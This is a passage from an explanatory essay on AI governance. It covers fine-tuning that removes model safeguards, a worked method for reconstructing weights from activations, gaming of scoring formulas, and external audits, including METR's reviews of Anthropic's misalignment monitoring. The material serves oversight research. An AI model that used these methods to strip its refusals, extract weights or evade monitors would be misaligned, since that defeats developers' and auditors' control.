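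Their results do not fully support such a strong conclusion. On questions the models had not trained on, the unfiltered model scored 60.0 per cent and the rescaled filtered model 54.0 per cent, so some of the gap remained. Each figure averages only three runs, which varied a fair amount. Training was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study, and a filtered model might fall behind later, when it needs facts it has never seen. But Rosati and colleagues show that the number of training steps is an unreliable measure of resistance. They also built a simple model that contained no information about the right answers and learned them in a single step, so missing information alone cannot guarantee slow recovery.

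#### Suppressing a subject during training

Filtering withholds information from a model but doesn't hinder it from learning the subject in other ways. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from the training data but, every 50 training steps, trained the model in reverse on some of them for one step, which made it worse at predicting medical text.

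They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. "Unlearning" means they trained a filtered model, then tried to remove what was left of the knowledge.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
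| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times harder to retrain than filtering alone did, and its advantage grew with model size. Even so, 2 million tokens is only about as much text as 15 or 20 books. Suppression had little effect on general ability but made the models somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

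These numbers are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi's models only had to predict medical text as well as a small unfiltered model did, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a larger model could answer difficult questions. The difference therefore doesn't show that filtering works 3,000 times better in biology than in medicine.

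Filtering also removes knowledge that can help a vaccine researcher. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models could give the public a filtered model and offer trusted users the unfiltered one. A developer that publishes weights could release the filtered version and keep the unfiltered one on its servers for vetted users.

### Testing the worst case before release

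No safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning, so a developer can estimate how dangerous a model would be without any. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers acted as an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

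Altering the released model cut its refusal rate to nearly 0 per cent, with little loss of ability. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored higher than human experts. Evaluators who tested only the released model would have learned almost nothing about what an attacker could get from it.

OpenAI compared the altered models with o3, a closed model that it considered below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3. It did no better than o3 at hacking, and neither model could complete any simulated network attacks without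 hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level.

Wallace and colleagues also considered marginal risk. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. They probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added, because they did not fine-tune the other models in the same way. But they may have underestimated its full potential, because they had relatively little specialist training data and did not restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

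The test also provides some evidence on filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved certain biological data in gpt-oss's training, but this apparently made little difference, since the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without that reduction. The finding does not contradict the results from *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the data is a much milder measure than removing nearly all of it.

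This kind of test has a conflict of interest, because the company that wants to release the model also decides how hard to attack it. Outsiders can repeat the test once the weights are public, but by then the developer cannot withdraw them. Charnock and colleagues propose giving outsiders deeper access before release, which would let them run the test first.

The result also applies only to that model at that time. It was reassuring because o3 was below the High level, but OpenAI had already begun to treat a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Open-weight models have become much better since then, as AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro show. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider the total risk as well as the marginal risk, because many small increases can add up.

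### What attackers have been using

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It also said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

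This is good evidence that criminals now find open models useful and that the risk from them is no longer confined to laboratory tests. It does not show that the attackers had to break any safeguards. Ordinary hacking tasks often look like legitimate security work, and gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking tests, even before anyone altered it.

Nor does it show how many of the attacks would have happened without open models. The trade in resold access suggests that some of the attackers could have used resold accounts instead, and that account checks on hosted models are far from perfect. But a developer can close a resold account once it discovers it, while nobody can take back a downloaded model. How much open models add to the risk therefore depends partly on how long resold accounts last and what they cost. An attacker loses little by using resold accounts if they are cheap and last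 for months, but an open model is much more useful if developers close those accounts within days.

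## Do people game a system once they know how it decides?

A lender that publishes its scoring formula has to worry that applicants will use it to raise their scores without becoming any more likely to repay. Welfare offices and companies that rank web pages or filter spam have a similar concern. The lender does not have to worry about fine-tuning or steering, because its formula has no safeguards to remove.

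People can respond to a published rule in two ways. *Gaming* changes the score but not the thing the designer wants to measure, while *improvement* changes both. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that chooses pupils by the number of books in their homes, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Parents can then buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

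It is often unclear whether an applicant has become a better borrower or only gamed the formula. Someone who stops missing payments has probably improved, while someone who opens a second credit card to look more experienced probably hasn't. Paying off an overdraft the week before applying could be either. If a formula relies on habits that actually cause people to repay, publishing it may even do some good, because applicants learn what to work on.

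### A published threshold of 600

Hardt and colleagues treat gaming as a game with two moves, which they call *strategic classification*. The designer publishes a rule, *f*, and each person then decides whether to change their features from *x* to some *y*. They choose the *y* that maximises

(value of the result that *f* gives *y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

where *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of the change. A rejected person therefore changes only if acceptance costs less than it is worth.

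Suppose a lender accepts scores of 600 or more, a loan is worth 50 units to every applicant, and each extra point costs one unit. Before anyone reacts, 600 is the right threshold, because people who score at least 600 repay and the others don't. Someone with 570 points will pay 30 units to reach 600. Someone with 540 would have to pay 60, so she doesn't raise her score. The lender can anticipate this and raise the threshold to 650.

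| Original score | Threshold of 600 | Threshold of 650 |
|---|---|---|
| 550 or less | Rejected, pays nothing | Rejected, pays nothing |
| 551 to 599 | Accepted, pays 1 to 49 | Rejected, pays nothing |
| 601 to 649 | Accepted, pays nothing | Accepted, pays 1 to 49 |
| 650 or more | Accepted, pays nothing | Accepted, pays nothing |

The higher threshold makes the lender's decisions almost perfect again. The only exception is an applicant with exactly 600, who would just break even by raising her score and so doesn't. But the burden now falls on qualified applicants. Someone with 620 was always a good risk, yet she must now spend 30 units on points that give the lender no new information about her.

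Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the *social burden*. They define it as the average amount that qualified people would have to pay to be accepted:

*B*(*f*) = average of [lowest cost of acceptance under *f*], over qualified people

At a threshold of 600 the burden is zero. Milli and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of costs, improving accuracy by guarding against gaming always increases the burden. They suggest that designers consider a compromise. For example, a threshold of 625 would keep out everyone below 576 and impose a burden of at most 25 units on qualified applicants.

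The burden can also fall unequally. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. With a higher threshold, a larger share of reliable Black borrowers than of reliable white borrowers would therefore have to raise their scores to qualify. People also differ in how easily they can raise a score. If a poorer applicant must spend two units per point instead of one, she will try to reach 650 only if she starts above 625. The lender would then lose reliable borrowers with scores between 600 and 625.

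This model measures accuracy against people's original features, so every change counts as gaming, even real improvement. If the applicants who climbed from 570 to 600 did it by paying their bills on time for a year, many of them may now be good borrowers, and a lender would be wrong to raise its threshold to keep them out.

#### Making gaming more expensive

Designers can also choose features that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but one meant to send people to a malicious website is useless without the link. The researchers' classifier, which accounted for how hard each feature is to change, beat a standard one even when they simulated only a little gaming and some of their estimates of that difficulty were wrong.

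*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) describes another option, which is to audit some applications. Suppose the lender checks one application in ten and the penalty for a false statement is 500 units. The expected penalty for lying is then 50 units, which cancels out the value of the loan. The only burden on honest applicants is an occasional check. But audits deter only lying, so they don't deter the applicant with a second credit card, who has told the truth.

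### Does it help to hide the rule?

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" to gaming, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from the decisions it produces. In Germany, for instance, campaigners collected data from the public to try to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit bureau SCHUFA.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens when people have to guess the rule. They define the *price of opacity* as

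err(*f*, *g*) − err(*f*, *f*)

where *f* is the real rule and *g* is what people believe it to be. The first term is the share of wrong decisions when people respond to their guess, and the second is the share when they know the rule. If the difference is positive, secrecy makes the decisions worse.

Suppose the lender keeps its threshold of 650 secret and applicants guess 640. Those who raise their scores will stop at 640, and the lender will reject them. Everyone who started between 601 and 649 loses a loan that they would have got under the published rule and would have repaid. A guess of 660 would do far less damage, because only those who started between 601 and 610 would lose out. They would think a loan wasn't worth raising their scores that far.

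Ghalme and colleagues proved that the price of opacity is positive whenever

P(result changes) > 2 · err(*f*, *f*)

The left-hand side is the share of people who get a different result because the rule is secret. Secrecy can correct a decision only if the published rule would have got it wrong, so the share of people whose decisions it corrects is at most the published rule's error rate, err(*f*, *f*). All the other changes turn right decisions into wrong ones. If the published rule misjudges 5 per cent of people, for example, secrecy must cause more errors than it corrects once it changes the result for over 10 per cent.

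Secrecy can also improve decisions. Suppose the lender has left its threshold at 600, and applicants guess that it is 590. Those who try to game the formula stop at 590, and the lender correctly rejects them. Secrecy therefore helps a designer who hasn't allowed for gaming, but it causes trouble for one who has raised the threshold and relies on qualified people knowing what score they need.

Ghalme and colleagues also ran a simulation with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending website. When the simulated applicants knew a rule designed to resist gaming, the rule was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier that nobody gamed. Hiding the rule reduced its accuracy by about nine percentage points when each applicant could learn from only a few other people's results, and still reduced it by about four points when each could learn from 4,096.

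Keeping the rule secret favours applicants with well-informed friends. In the simulation, when applicants had few results to learn from, about half of the qualified ones missed out on a loan they would have got under the published rule. One would have qualified without changing anything, but the website had rejected nearly everyone she knew, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and was rejected.

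The researchers used real loan requests but hypothetical reactions from applicants, and they judged decisions against the website's own risk ratings rather than actual repayments. They also assumed the lender would use the same rule whether or not it was public. A lender that knew how people would guess the rule could design a better secret one, though it would rarely know this. Lenders can also reveal only part of a rule, an option that *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) explores.

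### Gaming outside the models

People do game real systems, including secret ones. Milli and colleagues mention creditworthy Americans who open new credit lines just to improve their scores, and self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. These examples show that secrecy doesn't prevent gaming, but they don't show how much more gaming there would be if the companies published their formulas.

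Colombia provides more direct evidence. Its government used a poverty score to decide which families could receive welfare, and in the late 1990s it gave local officials the formula. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that an unusually large number of families then scored just inside the limit. The effect was stronger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that local politicians did much of the manipulation. A government that gives the formula only to its own staff may therefore still be giving it to some of the people most likely to misuse it.

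### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model, which combined 315 facts about each person into a risk score between 0 and 1. In an average year, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers. Some only had to show documents, but investigators searched the homes of others.

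The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and published their findings in March 2023. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe the tests in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. To measure the effect of gender, they scored everyone in the data once as a man and once as a woman, as in the hiring audit described earlier.

In this test, the model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. It flagged people with poor Dutch 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch, and the archetype of a migrant mother over five times as often as that of a single Dutch man. Age had the largest effect of any single factor, and younger people got higher scores. The model's scores for young people were based on very little data. Only 52 people in the training data, about 0.4 per cent, were under 27, although this group made up about 7 per cent of the city's welfare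 recipients.

The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50 per cent better at finding fraud than choosing people at random. Braun and colleagues did not know which people in the data had committed fraud, so they could show that the model gave women higher scores than otherwise identical men, but not whether it was more often wrong about women. The training data also contained a much larger share of rule-breakers than the city's welfare population did, so the exact ratios might have been different in practice.

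The journalists could have run the gender and language tests without the model file, using an interface that scored invented people. They would still have needed the list of inputs to know what to change, and the training data to see how few young people it contained. The city had refused to release that data for privacy reasons, but accidentally included it in the code of some charts.

#### The city's argument about gaming

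The journalists needed a year to get the model file. According to the Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), the reporting team's own account, Rotterdam and authorities in the other countries the team approached argued that fraudsters could use such files to game the system. The journalists replied that this was "completely baseless", because people cannot change their age and can hardly change most of the other characteristics the model used.

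This answer works for the most influential inputs, but not for all 315. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) mentions that the model also counted how often someone had emailed the city, which people can easily change.

The reply also doesn't address a different risk. A middle-aged man who speaks fluent Dutch could use the model to learn that his score is low, then cheat with less fear of an investigation, without changing anything about himself. Random checks are a good defence because they leave everyone with some chance of being investigated, and Rotterdam already chose some people at random.

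Days after an appeal hearing in September 2022, the city agreed to release the file. By then it had stopped using the model, partly because it had found bias it couldn't remove. The release can't show whether people would have gamed the model, but it carried much less risk than publishing one still in use. After the investigation, the city dropped its plan to build a replacement, according to Lighthouse Reports.

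### What people have a right to know

Other authorities refuse to disclose their systems because a private company built them. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, reports that American agencies regularly cite trade secrets to refuse requests for information about their systems. Some sent the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit, copies of contracts that required tests of a fraud-detection system, but refused to release the results. Trade secrecy protects a company's commercial interests, so it can block disclosure even when nobody could game the system.

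The European Union's highest court dealt with this conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this rating. The company told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good. It refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

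An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the woman scored by Dun & Bradstreet needed at least the formula, the data about her and the value assigned to each factor. The expert thought the company should also give her other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check this information.

The Court of Justice took a different approach on 27 February 2025, when it ruled that EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. A complex formula does not satisfy this right, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. The lender in the earlier example could tell its rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment.

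Such an explanation is far more useful to her than a page of algebra, but it also tells her what to change. If the advice is to stop missing payments, the lender should be glad when people follow it. If the advice is to open a second credit card, the lender has a badly designed formula and the explanation will expose it. (Enough explanations of this kind could also help someone copy the formula.)

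The ruling also requires a company that claims a trade secret to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's rights and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Outside review is valuable because an applicant usually can't tell whether an explanation is true. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation did not match its decision, and someone with access to the formula could find out why.

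The right covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person. It is less clear whether the right would cover a system like Rotterdam's, which selected people for officials to investigate. Because the right belongs to the person affected, it doesn't help a journalist who wants to examine a whole system.

In *Sentencia 1119/2025* (11 September 2025), Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the source code of BOSCO, the program that checks whether households qualify for help with their electricity bills. Civio, the Spanish organisation that brought the case, had first asked for the code in 2018 (Civio, 2025). The court relied on the public's right to government information and rejected the claim that intellectual property or national security could place an absolute limit on that right.

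Gaming is a weaker objection to disclosure for BOSCO than it was in Rotterdam. BOSCO applies eligibility rules that the government has already published, so applicants should learn little more from code that implements those rules correctly. If the code contains a mistake, some people might exploit it, but others can use the code to show that the program wrongly refused them help.

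## Can auditors be given the internals without leaks?

Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company with a trade secret can show its formula to an authority or a court without publishing it. An official can read a scoring formula on a few sheets of paper. A language model's weights are harder to show safely, because an auditor has to run them to learn anything, and anyone who takes a copy has the whole model.

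Developers can keep the weights behind a remote interface, let auditors rehearse on a mock model, run the audit inside protected hardware, host auditors on site, or rely on contracts. Most serious proposals combine several of these, because each leaves some risk that another can reduce.

### Remote interfaces

With a remote interface, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the auditor sends programs to run there. To find out whether a chatbot internally represents its users' politics, for example, the auditor could send a program that trains a probe and returns only the probe's accuracy. If the interface accepts any analysis the auditor sends, it provides de facto white-box access.

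The best-known working system is the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service led from Northeastern University. It runs open-weight models for researchers who lack the hardware. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to read or change, and the service runs it and returns the requested values. It has hosted Llama 3.1 405B, so size is not the main obstacle to remote analysis. The service can safely return raw activations because anyone can already download that model, but the developer of a closed model has to worry that someone will use the activations to rebuild the weights.

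#### How activations can give away the weights

Casper and colleagues point out that withholding the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent copying. Sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be safe, but even without the weights, an auditor might be able to reconstruct them from the product of the weights and the activations they multiply.

Suppose a unit in the network receives two activations and multiplies each by a weight. An auditor might reasonably ask how much each input contributed to the unit's output, and the interface reports contributions of 6 and −4. If the auditor can also see that the activations were 2 and 4, they can divide to recover the weights, 3 and −1.

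It hardly helps to report only the total. The first prompt then gives the equation 2*w*₁ + 4*w*₂ = 2. A second prompt, with activations of 1 and 3 and a total of 0, gives *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ = 0. The only solution is again 3 and −1. The same method works for a whole matrix of weights, *W*. If the columns of *A* are the activations that go into the matrix for different tokens, and the columns of *Z* are the results that come out, then

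*W* = *ZA*⁻¹

An auditor who can read the activations on both sides of a weight matrix could recover the matrix, given as many independent sets of input activations as there are numbers in each set. For many of the matrices in Llama 3.1 405B, that number is 16,384. The model computes new activations for every token, so a few long documents could supply enough, though rounding would make the recovered matrix less exact. Customers who saw only logits could recover just the last matrix of OpenAI's models, but someone with this access to every matrix could recover them all.

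A developer can reduce this risk by returning conclusions instead of raw activations. A probe's accuracy, for example, is a single number that reveals almost nothing about the weights. The developer can also limit how much data leaves the server. At one gigabyte a day, sending out the 810 gigabytes of a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B would take more than two years. This limit does not protect small secrets, such as a prompt of perhaps half a page that gets past the model's safeguards.

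These restrictions also give the developer an excuse to refuse an embarrassing analysis. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone settle the dispute, but they don't say who. The other main drawback is that an interface flexible enough for auditors and strict enough for developers is difficult to build.

### Rehearsing on a mock model

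Auditors who can't see a model will often write programs that fail on it. In one proposal described by Casper and colleagues, the developer gives auditors full access to a mock model and mock data. The auditors write and debug their tests on these, then submit the finished program to run on the real model and data. The mock model could have the same structure as the real one but random weights, so a program written for the mock would also run on the real model.

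Rehearsing on a mock model catches programming errors but does little to show what the auditors will find. Random weights contain no information about users' politics, so the auditor with the probe could not use the mock model to choose which layer to examine, and would do better to submit a program that tries every layer. If the results were puzzling, the auditor would have to think of an explanation, write another program and wait for the developer to run it. Practising on an open-weight model would be more informative because its weights are trained, but the closed model might store the same information differently.

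The mock model reveals the structure of the real one, including its width, which OpenAI wanted to keep secret for two of its models. A submitted program could also contain hidden code that sends out the weights, so the developer will want to read it before running it. The developer then learns how the auditor tests the model, and could train the next version to pass those tests.

### Secure enclaves

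A secure enclave could keep both the developer's weights and the auditor's test questions secret. It is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. Each side supplies its data in encrypted form. Before either releases its key, the hardware produces a signed record of the program it has loaded, and both sides check that this is the program they agreed on. The program then runs the test and outputs only the agreed result.

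*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) treats input privacy and output privacy as separate problems. An enclave mainly protects the inputs. If the agreed program returns activations, the auditor can still use them to solve for the weights. The paper also lists input verification as a separate problem. The signed record identifies the program, but the auditor still needs a way to check that the developer supplied the model its customers use rather than a better-behaved one.

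In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model with at most 1.5 billion weights, as a stand-in for a private one. It was a useful test of the procedure, but Llama 3.1 405B is at least 270 times larger and would have to be spread over many chips, with protected connections between them. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. They think such privacy tools will probably have to become more efficient and less laborious before anyone can rely on them for large models.

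The security of enclaves also depends on the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, sometimes by physically tampering with the machine. If the machine is in the developer's data centre, such tampering puts the auditor's questions at more risk than the weights. A third party could host the machine instead, but the developer would then have to send its encrypted weights off-site.

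### Working on the developer's premises

Auditors who work in the developer's offices can use the real model on the developer's own computers. They can look at a result and try something else the same afternoon. Casper and colleagues recommend this arrangement for auditors who need unrestricted white-box access, and compare it with nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities.

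The developer has to provide space, equipment and staff to supervise visiting auditors, who may not be able to bring their own tools. Charnock and colleagues list some common precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each person needs, and logs of which files people open. The logs protect the developer, but they also let it see what the auditors are examining, which could be a problem if the audit is investigating the developer's conduct.

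In March 2025 Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but said it was not yet feasible. By October 2026 it had become feasible for at least one company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. They probably have much more access than earlier evaluators did, but it is not necessarily white-box access, since most employees of an AI company do not need to handle the weights.

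Searching evaluators' bags does not stop them from remembering what they learn. Charnock and colleagues mention the risk that an evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could unintentionally pass some of this knowledge to another. This matters in practice because a few organisations do much of the work. METR, for example, worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies. But Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk, because AI companies regularly hire researchers from one another.

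### Contracts and penalties

Auditors usually sign a confidentiality agreement regardless of the technical arrangements. Casper and colleagues take financial auditing as their model. American accountants who audit listed companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and follow its standards. The law also restricts their conflicts of interest, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can act against those who profit from what they learn.

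A contract is cheap compared with an enclave and can cover things that no interface can control, such as what an auditor tells a friend. But it works only by threatening a penalty after a leak, and a small non-profit could never pay for the damage from leaking a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Losing a licence to audit would be a more realistic punishment, but there is no established licence for AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and a body modelled on the accounting board to oversee the auditors.

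Contracts also don't deter outside attackers. METR (2026) reports in *Update on Security at METR* that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers systematically probed its systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A developer that sends confidential files to an evaluator therefore depends on the evaluator's security as well as its honesty, which is a good reason to keep the most sensitive material on the developer's own machines.

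A confidentiality clause can also be too broad, letting a developer suppress a finding just because it is embarrassing. Auditors therefore need an explicit right to publish their conclusions, and they must agree with the developer in advance on what it may remove.

### What evaluators usually get

Researchers broadly agree that developers could give outsiders deeper access at an acceptable risk. Much of the remaining work is deciding which audits need which access and building the systems to provide it, and practice has lagged behind. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reviewed published evaluations and found that outside evaluators often had only black-box access. The companies gave them little technical information, much of it impossible to check. In one case, OpenAI gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which leaked almost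 nothing but was useful only if METR believed it.

AISI and the research organisation Apollo also had less than a week each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In that time, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Giving evaluators longer may delay the release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that they end up testing the wrong version.

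Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which cover information and time as well as the model itself.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, raw reasoning traces, and versions with fewer safeguards | System prompt, topics in the training data, description of the safeguards | At least 20 working days |
| 2 | Also fine-tuning, output probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Also a detailed description of the company's own test methods | At least 20 working days |
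| 3 | Also activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

They think leading companies could offer level 2 now without much security risk. As of January, they knew of no case in which an outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. Their survey relied on public information, so it would have missed any confidential arrangement.

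One column of the table cannot substitute for another. A complete description of the training data will not reveal a backdoor that the developer doesn't know about, and a week is too short for an evaluator to do much with gradients. A developer that is worried about leaking one kind of secret can still share another, for example by allowing deep access to the model while saying little about how it was trained.

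Brundage and colleagues instead rank audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest of their four levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly assess only a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best that the industry achieved in January 2026, and they want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon. There, auditors use more confidential information and look at the company as a whole. At the top level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say that neither the technology nor the institutions for the upper two levels exist yet.

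They think auditors should also see governance records and interview staff, because a company's procedures can be as important as its models. If material is too sensitive to hand over, they suggest showing it to only some of the auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system analyse it and report the result. They also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, since a company may alter its models or safeguards within days of an audit.

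### What METR learned from confidential documents

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much difference documents can make, even without access to the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The argument's eight claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that Anthropic's monitoring and other precautions would probably prevent much of the harm.

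The public version of Anthropic's Risk Report leaves some material out. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) bases METR's October assessment on the internal version alone. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

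After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who had read only the published report would therefore have thought better of the safeguards. Access to the weights would have made this view hard to correct, because weights do not show which conversations a monitoring system missed or how staff responded to its warnings. The weights could be more useful for finding faults in the model that Anthropic's own methods miss, which was the other problem Jurkovic and colleagues raised.

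Anthropic had the right to veto this review or remove parts of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. The reviewers had started before the on-site arrangement and did not have the deeper access it provided.

Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. After reading additional confidential material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

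#### When the readers cannot see the evidence

METR got much more information for two documents that it published on 5 November. For one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators saw a private version of the August report and extensive other data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but they thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then.

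Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, can check much less of its reasoning than they might like. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had most informed them. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

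Readers can at least see from the table what kind of evidence is missing. But METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another competent evaluator might have interpreted the same evidence differently, and outsiders have no way to find out. With deep access, outsiders have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is an improvement only if they have better reasons to trust the evaluator.

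Brundage and colleagues suggest a partial solution. Auditors could publish a summary but give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. A second team could also read the same material. This would be slower and more expensive, but it would show how much the conclusions depend on which team draws them.

### What the rules require

The European Commission has the strongest legal power to demand access. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many tasks, if the documents it has requested are not enough to show whether the provider follows the law, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can request access through a programming interface or other suitable technical means, including source code. A company that refuses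 risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allowed the Commission to enforce these rules from August 2026.

The article does not mention weights, activations or gradients. "Other suitable technical means" could well include them, but a company might argue that a particular request goes too far. The Commission may use this power when it sees a reason, but nobody has a right to a routine audit under it. Independent researchers can get access under it only if the Commission appoints them.

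The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers ordinary evaluations in more detail, but signing it is voluntary. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, about four times as long as the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. For monitoring after release, signatories must provide the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with those versions' reasoning traces.

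The Code does not precisely define appropriate access to a model. It allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to their own three levels. On their reading, a company must offer at least black-box access with reasoning traces and some confidential information, and white-box access goes beyond what the Code currently expects. They acknowledge that other readings are possible. Because the Code's standard depends partly on what companies already do, the minimum could rise if a few developers offered more.

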